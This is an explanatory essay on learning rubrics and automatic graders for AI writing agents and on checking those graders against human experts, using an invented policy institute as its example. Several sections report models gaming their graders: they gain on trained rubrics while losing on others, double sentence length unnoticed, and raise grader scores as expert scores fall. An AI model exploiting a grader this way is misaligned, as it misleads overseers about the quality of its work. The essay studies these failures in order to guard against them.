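The team also compared outputs by eye, without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. They found that the untrained model crammed its paper sections with unnecessary detail and filled its stories with clichéd similes.

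If the two models were equally good, the trained one would win by 16 to 2 or better less than once in a thousand tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The choice of judges is a larger problem. They had designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove, so they may have noticed those faults more than other readers would. They were experts on their own papers, but not necessarily on fiction. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so the results don't show that it writes as well as the human authors or Claude. Judgments from twenty outside editors with no stake in the method would be much better evidence than another benchmark.

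### Weak exemplars and weak graders

To check whether the learned rubrics measured quality, the team applied them to papers of different standards. High-quality human sections scored 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's, medium-quality ones 0.95 above, and low-quality ones 0.37 above. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, the three gaps should have been about the same. The result also suggests that the method would learn much less from mediocre exemplars, although nobody tried learning a new rubric from them.

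There are two reasons for caution. First, the rubrics may partly be detecting human authorship as well as quality, since even the low-quality sections beat GPT-5.6. Second, Muse Spark 1.1 sorted the papers by quality and picked the 13 exemplars from 400 candidates, so a method for correcting models' judgement relied on a model's judgement from the start. Choosing among human papers may be easier for a model than comparing human with model prose, but a team with access to editors would do better to let them choose. This concern is weaker for the novels and Wikipedia articles, because prize committees had recognised the novelists and Wikipedia's reviewers had approved the articles.

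A good rubric also needs a capable grader. The team gave the same learned rubrics to four graders. On papers, all four scored the human text higher than the model's, by similar margins. The weakest grader, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the model's text higher on stories (by 0.55 points) and Wikipedia articles (by 0.39), while the other three favoured the human text on both. Qwen3.5-27B may be able to tell whether a conclusion lists datasets, but not whether a paragraph matches a novelist's voice.

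The model that revises the prompt matters too. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 both found rubrics that favoured the experts, whereas Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to. But good rubrics, once found, can work with more than one strong grader. Both GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 ranked human sections higher when using the same rubrics.

As in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the rubric writer can also see the expert's answer. When it saw the missing section, the gap on held-out papers grew from 1.79 to 2.49 points with GPT-5.6 as grader. A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a better rubric, because part of the increase could come from criteria that reward matching what the original happened to say.

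### What training did to the writing

The first round of training on papers had a serious side effect:

| Stage | First-round rubrics | Second-round rubrics | Third-round rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The model went from below the human standard to above it on the rubrics it had trained on, but lost 3.4 points on the second set and gained nothing on the third. Anyone who looked only at the first column would have concluded that the model now wrote better than the experts. After the second round, it had regained the points it had lost and improved on the third set.

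The second set of rubrics came from comparing experts with the newly trained model, so it targeted that model's new faults. It isn't a good general measure of expert writing, because most of the untrained models scored above 10 on it, meaning they scored higher than the human authors. A team should therefore keep the earlier rubrics when it learns new ones, as the Meta researchers did, and treat each set as a list of known faults.

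Training on stories changed the prose in ways the rubric didn't catch. These are averages per passage:

| Feature | Human | Before training | After training | With the code-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Questions and exclamations per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

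The untrained model's sentences were too short, and training made them much too long. The grader might approve of any one long sentence and still miss that the average had doubled. A short program can count words exactly, so the team added a second reward based on twelve such features:

reward = rubric score × average of the twelve feature scores

A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of its value in the human passage, based on how much human passages normally vary. Beyond that, its score falls steadily to a minimum at four standard deviations. This scoring brought sentence length, paragraphs and semicolons much closer to the human figures while the rubric score stayed at 8.2, but questions and exclamations remained rare. Its purpose is also narrow, since matching a novelist's punctuation doesn't ensure that the prose is interesting.

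### When the human text isn't better

RL-XAR assumes that the human version is better in every pair, without asking anyone to compare the two. DITTO makes the same assumption about demonstrations. The researchers' judgments of literature reviews support this assumption for skilled work that needs an argument about a whole field. The human drafts differed most from the best AI system's in how they organised the field and suggested new research.

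The assumption that human work is better than AI work fails for Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models, whose passages the trained writers preferred to human ones. A rubric learned from those pairs would have been designed to favor the passages the experts liked less. The assumption is also doubtful for ordinary human work. Tutone and colleagues' human stories came from a Reddit forum, and readers rated them about the same as the AI stories. In 2025, professionals taking part in *GDPval* judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as or better than a human expert's in 47.6% of cases, and models have improved a lot since.

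Published research may still have room for improvement. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to find scientific texts clearer and more exciting after a language model had revised them, though they preferred a substantial share of the originals. Participants in *LLM or Human?* chose AI-edited abstracts 45% of the time, and human-written and fully AI-generated ones 27–28% of the time each. These results suggest that model prose improves on expert prose in some ways, and RL-XAR could train those improvements away. They don't show that a model can write a good section by itself, because the edited versions kept the researchers' ideas.

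The assumption also becomes less reliable as the method succeeds. In the first round, most model drafts may be clearly worse than the exemplars. By the third, perhaps half are just as good, but the criteria are still revised to favor the exemplars. If the two are equal in quality, any remaining differences will be matters of habit, such as how often the writer uses semicolons. Stopping when no gap remains doesn't solve this, because a sufficiently good detector could find a gap between two equally good writers.

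The simplest safeguard is to have experts compare a sample of the pairs blind before each round. Suppose the invented policy institute wants a rubric for its agent's briefings. The agent writes its own version of each of the thirty exemplars from the original request and sources. The editors read the pairs without knowing which version is which and prefer the human briefing in 22 of them. Most of the other eight are summaries of new studies, which the agent already does well.

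If the institute used all thirty pairs, the rubric might penalise the agent for what made its summaries better. The institute should learn the rubric from some of the 22 pairs and keep the rest to test it. For the summaries, it could use the agent's best versions as new exemplars if the editors would be happy to publish them.

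## Checking an automatic grader against the experts

Once the hypothetical policy institute has a rubric, it can check its grader by having the editors and the grader evaluate the same drafts separately and comparing the results.

### Labelling, adjusting and testing

The editors should label the drafts without seeing the grader's scores. An editor who knows that a draft has passed may look less carefully for faults, which would make the grader seem more accurate than it is. *Align judges with humans*, a guide to adjusting graders from the software company Databricks, has experts review and correct the grader's assessments. This collects corrections quickly, but it is a poor test of the grader.

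The sample should resemble the work the grader will score and include plenty of failures. Databricks requires at least ten labelled examples, recommends 50 to 100, and suggests that at least 30% should be poor work. It also asks experts to explain their ratings. If the grader compares two pieces of work, their order should be random. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of design comparisons in which the better item was apparently on the same side about 92% of the time, so a grader could have scored that well by always choosing that side. The team randomised the sides and removed clues from the file names.

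The institute then divides the labelled drafts into two parts. It uses one part to adjust the grader, for example by reading where the grader and the experts disagree and rewriting the grader's instructions. It saves the other part to test the grader after the adjustments are finished. If a disappointing result leads to another change, the next test needs new drafts.

A grader can be adjusted without rewriting its instructions. In *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a grader scores each piece of work on several criteria in one call. A small statistical model, trained on a few human labels, then converts those scores into a prediction of the human verdict. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, this raised F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, from 78% to 86%. On another test, scores from a small open model adjusted this way had a correlation of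 0.70 with human scores, compared with 0.60 for an unadjusted GPT-4.1.

The method probably works because some graders detect what matters but weight it badly. If a grader gives too much credit for fluent prose, the statistical model can learn to discount its fluency score. But the model can't detect a fault that none of the scores reflect.

Finally, the institute should compare the grader's verdicts with the editors' on each criterion as well as overall, because a grader can be reliable on one criterion and useless on another. The editors therefore have to label each criterion too, which takes longer but may make the labelling easier.

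### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't know what they are looking for before they start, although everything so far assumes that the editors do. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a task and writes several checks for each one, as code or as instructions for a grader. The user marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

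Nine people who built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to check a model's work on 100 tweets. The model had to name up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each tweet and describe them in a sentence, without treating hashtags as names. The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they discovered those criteria through marking, so their criteria changed as they went. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

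Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns.

Even a simple rule about hashtags was ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second. A third participant, unsure what the rule should be, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

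People can't set all their criteria in advance because they can't anticipate every fault. They may also not know how strict to be until they see how often a fault occurs and how good the rest of the work is. Changing the model or its prompt can also produce new faults. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants would have settled their criteria with more time, and compare them to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read students' work.

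The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens but weak evidence about how long it lasts. The participants were new to the task, had no stake in it and spent less than an hour on it. Editors who have judged briefings for years should be surprised less often, though an agent may make mistakes that no human author would.

Criteria drift also affects the labels, since an editor may judge the last draft by a different standard from the first. One participant gave some outputs bad marks only to be consistent with earlier ones, so consistent labels can still be wrong. The editors would do better to read about twenty drafts before agreeing on the criteria, then label the sample, and then recheck the drafts they labelled first. Several participants also found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single mark, and Shankar and colleagues suggest collecting a separate mark for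 each.

### Correcting the grader's pass rate

Suppose the institute's editors and its adjusted grader judge 100 new drafts, with these invented results:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors pass | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Editors fail | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The grader passes 54 of the 60 good drafts, a sensitivity of 0.90, and fails 28 of the 40 bad drafts, a specificity of 0.70. It agrees with the editors on 82 of the 100 drafts, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.62, just above the 0.61 that Chrome for Developers recommends. The institute might reasonably decide to use the grader.

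The grader then passes 50% of a large new batch of drafts. That doesn't mean the editors would pass half of them, because the grader passes 30% of bad drafts. If p is the share that the editors would pass, the grader's pass rate q should be:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving this for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.50 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) ≈ 0.33

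The editors would therefore pass only about a third of the new drafts. In a batch of 300, about 100 would be good and 200 bad. The grader would pass 90 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones, 150 in total. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction applies to the batch as a whole, not to any single draft. The editors agreed with 82% of the grader's passes in the original sample, but they would agree with only 60% (90 out of 150) in the new batch, because it has more bad drafts for the grader to pass by mistake. The institute could use the corrected rate to track its agent's progress, but it couldn't publish a draft just because the grader passed it.

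The 33% is also much less certain than it looks. The specificity comes from only 40 drafts, and a different 40 could easily have given 0.60 or 0.80. The usual approximation for the standard error is:

standard error = √[V(q) + p² × V(sensitivity) + (1 − p)² × V(specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here V(x) is x(1 − x)/n, where n is the number of drafts used to estimate x. If the new batch is so large that V(q) is close to zero, the standard error is 0.05 / 0.6, or about 8 percentage points, and the 95% range is roughly 17% to 50%. With only 200 drafts in the new batch, the range would widen to 13% to 53%.

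In this example, over 90% of the uncertainty from the labels comes from the bad drafts, so labelling more of those would help most. Four times as many labels for both good and bad drafts would halve the range for a large batch. The formula can't correct for a grader so weak that it passes good and bad drafts equally often, because its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the institute would have to divide by zero.

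### When the agent's work changes

The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new drafts as on the labelled ones. That is plausible if both come from the same agent doing the same kind of work. It becomes less plausible as the agent improves, because the remaining faults are often the ones the grader is worst at detecting.

Separate results for each criterion can reveal this risk. Suppose 20 of the 40 bad drafts didn't state the main finding until page two, and the other 20 made recommendations that the evidence couldn't support. The grader failed 19 of the first group but only 9 of the second. The overall specificity of 0.70 is the average of 0.95 for structure and 0.45 for evidence.

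After another round of corrections, the agent reliably puts the main finding on page one, and nearly all the remaining bad drafts are ones with unsupported recommendations. The grader's specificity falls to 0.45, although nobody has changed the grader. Suppose the editors would now pass 40% of drafts. The grader passes 69%, which the old correction adjusts to 65%. The institute would think that the share of acceptable briefings had risen from 33% to 65%, when it had risen only to 40%.

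A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% can be a sign that the old error rates no longer apply, but the mistake here produces a believable number. The editors can catch it reliably only by labeling a fresh sample whenever the agent, its instructions or the kind of request changes substantially.

### How good graders are now

In *GDPval*, professionals from 44 occupations took over an hour on average for each comparison, so OpenAI built a cheaper grader on GPT-5 to do the same job. The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A tie counted as half an agreement if the other judge chose a winner.

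The five-point gap is small, but random choices would have produced about 50% agreement, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement above that level. It also agreed less with experts on work by the more capable OpenAI models, which may reflect a bias towards its own kind of answer. Agreement between the grader and experts, and among the experts themselves, was highest on the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's and lost more often. Average agreement could therefore fall as agents improve, even if the grader stays the same.

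*GDPval* excludes 12 of the 220 public tasks from automatic grading, for reasons such as the grader having no internet access or being able to run only one programming language. These results date from October 2025, when OpenAI still recommended human experts for grading. A newer model would probably make a better grader.

Graders do much worse when the poorer answer looks better. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and general topics. They selected for difficulty, including pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. People then wrote a rubric for each request, usually with four to six yes/no criteria. Models had to choose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one:

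| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The models' own rubrics helped, but human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, so the models were evidently much better at applying good criteria than at writing them.

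One request gave an amount of money and asked what the savings would be after 30 years, but didn't give an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the grader preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it wrote, but reached 75% with only two of the human criteria and 85% with eight. Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they wrote matched none of the human ones. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which may be too harsh, since the software maintainers in *DoGBench* often agreed with an AI agent's criteria that they hadn't thought of themselves.

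The 22–28 point gap was measured on pairs chosen to be hard for automatic graders, and would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample. Still, the result limits how much we should conclude from criteria drift. The people who wrote these rubrics saw only the requests, not the answers, yet their criteria led graders to the right choice more than four times in five. Experts can state much of their standard in advance, at least for short requests, even if they have to add to it later.

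Even with human rubrics, the graders made mistakes on at least 15% of pairs. In one case, a grader found that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. A team could prevent some of these errors by having the grader judge each criterion separately and using a simple program to fail any work that misses an essential one.

### Research proposals, where graders are near chance

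The weakest results come from judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss. Ten researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

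Before these discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, so they hardly had a shared standard to test a grader against. Researchers who were strongly confident after a discussion agreed 68% of the time with others who hadn't taken part in that discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human accuracy of 77%. An alternative estimate was 83%, based on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

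The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the lowest score was 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so most of the scores were indistinguishable from guessing and the models' exact order means little. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

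Part of the problem is that the models often focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, even though they and the researchers had the same instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. Some models also changed their estimated probabilities by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

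Both the people and the models might have done better with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers had spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest, but most of the other models didn't improve consistently with more reasoning.

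### Why agreement varies so much

A test against experts shows less when the experts disagree with each other. If two editors agree no more often than chance would predict, a grader can't agree consistently with both, and we learn little about the grader from a low score. Such disagreement explains why it is hard to test graders on research proposals, but not why models fell so far short of 77% on the clearest pairs.

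A more important difference may be where the evidence for a judgement comes from. In *SycoEval-EM*, two physicians almost always agreed on whether a model had given in to a patient, because the answer was in the conversation. A grader has a good chance of getting that kind of question right. In *RubricBench*, the text also usually showed whether a response met the human criteria, which is why supplying the criteria helped so much.

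Judging a research proposal depends on things that aren't in it. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the researchers' discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, and 17% came from someone misreading the proposal. Discussion can clear up a misreading and a rubric can specify weights, but neither gives a grader years of experience seeing which experiments work.

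Examples of the researchers' preferences didn't reliably supply that experience either. The examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5, and the models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

For the invented institute, structure is a good criterion to leave to the grader, which caught 19 of the 20 drafts with a buried finding. Evidence is harder to leave to it. The grader may be missing unsupported recommendations because the rubric doesn't say how strong a study must be, or because the grader sees only the briefing. The institute could add a rule on study strength, supply the sources and test the grader on new drafts. If specificity for evidence stays near 0.45, the editors should continue to judge the recommendations themselves.

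## Collecting corrections and applying them in rounds

An editor who rejects a draft can mark it as failed, score it, rank it below another draft, rewrite the bad sentences, or explain what is wrong. These responses take different amounts of time and support different kinds of change in the next round.

### Verdicts, comparisons, edits and comments

A pass or fail is quick to give and directly measures whether the work meets the standard, but a fail doesn't show which sentence caused it. A score also shows roughly how bad the draft is, but people use scales very differently. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 trained writers scored AI-written paragraphs from 1 to 10. One writer's median score was 7 and another's was 2. The researchers rescaled each writer's scores to remove such differences, but this also removed any real difference in quality between the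 writers' batches.

Comparisons largely avoid this problem because a strict judge and a lenient one can still choose the same winner. Rankings are also efficient, since ranking four drafts gives six comparisons. But two separately written drafts differ in many ways, so the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. Both drafts may also be bad, and Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that choosing between two undesirable paragraphs does nothing to improve a model.

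They proposed edits instead. An edited draft differs from the original only where the writer saw a fault, and it should be better. The two versions therefore form a closely matched preference pair, much like an exemplar and its near miss. Their writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs of about 200 words, generated by three models from 2024, and labelled each edit with one of seven faults, such as cliché or unnecessary exposition. Writers were paid $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. That works out to $4 and about seven minutes per paragraph.

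Other writers thought the edits improved the paragraphs. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs that they hadn't seen. The versions edited by a writer had an average rank of 1.5, those edited by a model 2.0, and the unedited ones 2.5. The model rewrote passages that a writer had marked in half of the paragraphs, and passages that it had found itself in the other half. The two sets had the same average rank, so knowing where the faults were wasn't enough for these models to fix them as well as a writer could. Current models may rewrite better, but this result is a reason for an editor to supply a replacement sentence as well as underline the bad one.

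An edit doesn't show why the editor made it, though. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the overlap between the passages they changed was 0.57 out of 1. It fell to 0.23 when their labels for the fault also had to match. One writer called a phrase a cliché and another called it redundant, and both were right. Edits also work best for problems within sentences. If a briefing answers the wrong question, changing its phrases won't help much, but the editor can explain the problem in a comment. A comment can also state a rule that applies to other briefings.

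| Feedback | What it shows | What it leaves open | The expert's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the draft meets the standard | What was wrong | Reading one draft |
| Score | Roughly how good the draft is | What was wrong, and how strict the expert is | Reading one draft |
| Comparison | Which draft is better | Whether either is acceptable, and which difference mattered | Reading every draft |
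| Edit | Where a fault is and what would be better | The reason, and where else it applies | Reading and rewriting |
| Comment | The reason, and sometimes a general rule | The exact wording of a fix | Reading and writing a few sentences |

The invented policy institute could collect a verdict on every draft, a comment on every draft that fails, and edits only on drafts that are nearly good enough. Rewriting a hopeless draft takes the most time and leaves little of the original to compare with the new version.

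Edits can also serve as training data for a grader. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a small model on 1,000 of the edited paragraphs and the writers' scores. They tested it on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets. It averaged 74% accuracy, while GPT-4o scored 41% with no examples in its prompt and 54% with five. Adding more examples didn't help.

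The 74% overstates the grader's ability because one of the five datasets compared human writing with AI writing. The grader got 99.8% of those pairs right, but a program that only detects AI text got 100%. On the other four datasets, the grader averaged 68%. On the one that recorded ordinary users' preferences, it scored 51%, about the same as guessing. The grader was trained on writers' edits, so it is reasonable that it learned a lot about the faults of AI prose and apparently nothing about what the general public likes.

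The grader was still useful for choosing between drafts. A model produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and nine professional writers ranked the version the grader scored highest against a random edited version and the original. The grader's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the original. The writers agreed with the grader on 66% of pairs, and on 72% when its scores differed by more than a point. When the scores were within half a point, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time, so a team might use the grader for the clear cases and send the close ones to a person.

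The writers earned $100 for every ten of these three-way rankings, or $10 each, compared with $4 for editing a paragraph in the earlier study. The tasks were too different for a strict cost comparison, but ranking isn't necessarily cheap, because the judge has to read every version.

### Learning from ordinary replies

Users often correct an agent without being asked. They ask for a shorter version, point out an error or repeat an instruction the agent ignored. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train on these replies without ratings or a separate grader.

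The method uses the model's own ability to understand a complaint. Suppose a user asks for only YES or NO, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The researchers put the objection in the prompt and calculate how probable each token of the original answer would have been if the model had known about it. For the token yᵢ in an answer to request x, with the user's next message o, the training signal is:

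advantage = log [P(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)]

If the objection lowers a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the token's advantage is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely. Here, that would apply to the unwanted words after "YES". If the user instead changes the subject, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

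Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations that others had filtered for signs of feedback. Most of the gains were modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a general test scored by an automatic judge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and programming requests. Training on a random sample of conversations instead roughly halved Qwen3-8B's gains and slightly lowered its score on the difficult requests.

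Learning one person's preferences seemed to work much better. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted. However, another model simulated the user and judged the results. Real people are less consistent, and they often don't complain when they are unhappy.

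A general weakness of this kind of feedback is that a model can't learn from users who don't reply. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 filtered conversations had no second message, which could mean that the user was satisfied or had given up. Replies also show what the user wanted, which may not be what an expert would accept. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could reward misleading answers or deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. At the institute, a minister's adviser could reasonably teach the agent how long a briefing should be, but the editors would not want the adviser to teach it to accept weak evidence that supports the minister.

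### How specific the direction should be

A correction can be too vague to act on. *Aligning Autoresearch*, the Meta paper that introduced RL-XAR, also includes an experiment on how much detail an agent needs. In the experiment, Muse Spark 1.1 had to build a benchmark of ten research tasks that AI agents would find difficult. It revised the benchmark over ten rounds, using criticism from automatic reviewers and the scores of models that attempted the tasks.

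The people directing the agent gave it no aim, a one-sentence aim, or a detailed specification with a selected set of sources. One of the benchmarks tested whether an AI system could tell if a paper's authors had properly answered a reviewer's criticism. Lower scores mean that the agent built a harder benchmark:

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
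| None; the agent chose the subject | 90.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The one-sentence aim barely changed the scores of two of the four models, while the detailed direction roughly halved the scores of three. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 had played no part in the revisions, so the agent hadn't just found weaknesses specific to the models it tested against. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, detailed direction lowered Nemotron's score from 75.4 to 52.0 but Claude Opus 5's only from 90.7 to 84.4.

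We can't tell how much of this came from the specification and how much from the sources, because the agent received both at once. A benchmark can also be hard without being good. The automatic reviewers rejected versions with leaked answers or impossible tasks, but they ran on the same model as the agent that built the benchmark, and no human experts rated the results.

The cleanest test came partway through building a third benchmark, on finding bugs that quietly make a model train badly. After five rounds, Muse Spark 1.1 still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run into two copies. One continued alone, and the other received three instructions: give the solver a job lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark 1.1 eventually scored 88.1 on the first copy's benchmark and 64.2 on the second's, and Nemotron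 scored 83.8 and 48.8. Each copy was run only once, but the two shared their first five rounds, so the instructions are the most likely cause of such a large gap.

All three instructions told the agent how to do something it was already trying to do. For a briefing, the equivalent would be something like "If the only evidence is one small study, recommend a larger trial and not a national programme", rather than "Be more careful with evidence".

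### Updating the grader as the agent improves

Detailed comments are expensive if an agent needs them on every draft. Ye and Benton tested whether a cheap grader could learn from comments on a small share of the drafts. Since a grader becomes less reliable as the agent learns to satisfy it, they kept asking the expert for more comments.

A stronger language model, rather than a person, served as the "expert". In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for an AI safety research proposal, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The experts critiqued each story or plan and scored it from 0 to 100. The grader started as the same model as the writer, to imitate a situation where the expert knows more than the system being trained.

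To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained the writers directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 judgements. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They measured every cheaper method by how much of this gain it achieved:

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

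A method that recovered 35% of the gap would therefore raise the story score by about 14 points. Training the writer against a grader given just the expert's instructions recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans, if training stopped at the best moment. Using the expert's comments to improve the writer's instructions, without changing its weights, recovered nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

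Their first method changed the grader's prompt but not its weights:

1. Collect new drafts from the writer, along with the expert's comments and scores.
2. Have a strong model write several rubrics, each based on ten of these drafts and the expert's assessments.
3. Test the rubrics on other drafts and keep the three that agree best with the expert.
4. Train the writer against the grader for 50 steps.
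5. Ask the expert to score 100 new drafts.
6. If the expert's average has not clearly fallen, repeat steps 4 and 5. If it has, return to step 1 and update the rubrics.

Step 5 is there because the grader's score can keep rising after the expert's score has started to fall. Ye and Benton found this damage hard to reverse, so it is important to stop promptly. The expert made most of their judgements for these checks and for choosing between rubrics, and very few for writing the rubrics.

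In the second method, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the grader on the expert's assessments, starting with a large batch and adding new ones every few hundred training steps. These graders were robust enough to update on a fixed schedule without checking for a fall each time.

| Method | Gap recovered: stories | Gap recovered: research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with the expert's instructions, no updates | 8% | 39% |
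| Rubric updates | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, less data | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, most data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Updating the rubric clearly improved the grading of stories, but on research plans the grader did no better than with its original instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a better grader than Qwen3-8B to begin with, so it may have had less to gain from a rubric. Putting a few of the expert's full assessments in the grader's prompt mostly failed, though giving the story grader separate examples for each topic recovered about 35% of the gap using around 5,000 judgements.

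Fine-tuning worked in both settings but needed a large first batch. For stories, a small amount of fine-tuning reduced the grader's agreement with the expert, and only more data or more passes through the data reversed this. The smallest successful version began with 3,000 assessments.

#### Comments are worth more than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story grader to predict only the expert's score, not the critique. They gave it as much data as their largest version, which had recovered the whole gap. In every round, the expert's opinion of the stories started to fall within 200 training steps. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but it soon collapsed again.

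In contrast, graders that learned only from the expert's comments recovered about 80% of the gap, matching graders trained on the same number of comments and scores together. A plausible reason is that a grader can predict a number from something incidental, such as story length, but has to identify actual faults to reproduce a critique. The missing comments may not explain all of the score-only grader's weakness, because it also calculated a number directly instead of writing out its reasoning.

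This finding should encourage editors who dislike scoring, but the expert model wrote a long, detailed critique every time. A grader could learn far less from a human editor's comment like "Too long, weak ending."

#### Choosing which drafts to show the expert

Ye and Benton tried giving an expert the drafts on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, or those on which the grader disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced rubrics that agreed better with the expert than random selection did. Two rubrics based on the same drafts differed more than the averages for the different selection methods did, so writing several rubrics and testing them was more useful.

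The test covered only prompts for the story grader, with five to ten drafts in each, so selection could still help in other cases. But a random sample also lets the institute estimate from its editors' verdicts how many drafts would pass. A sample of the most confusing drafts would make the agent look worse than it is.

#### Why the comments have to be fresh

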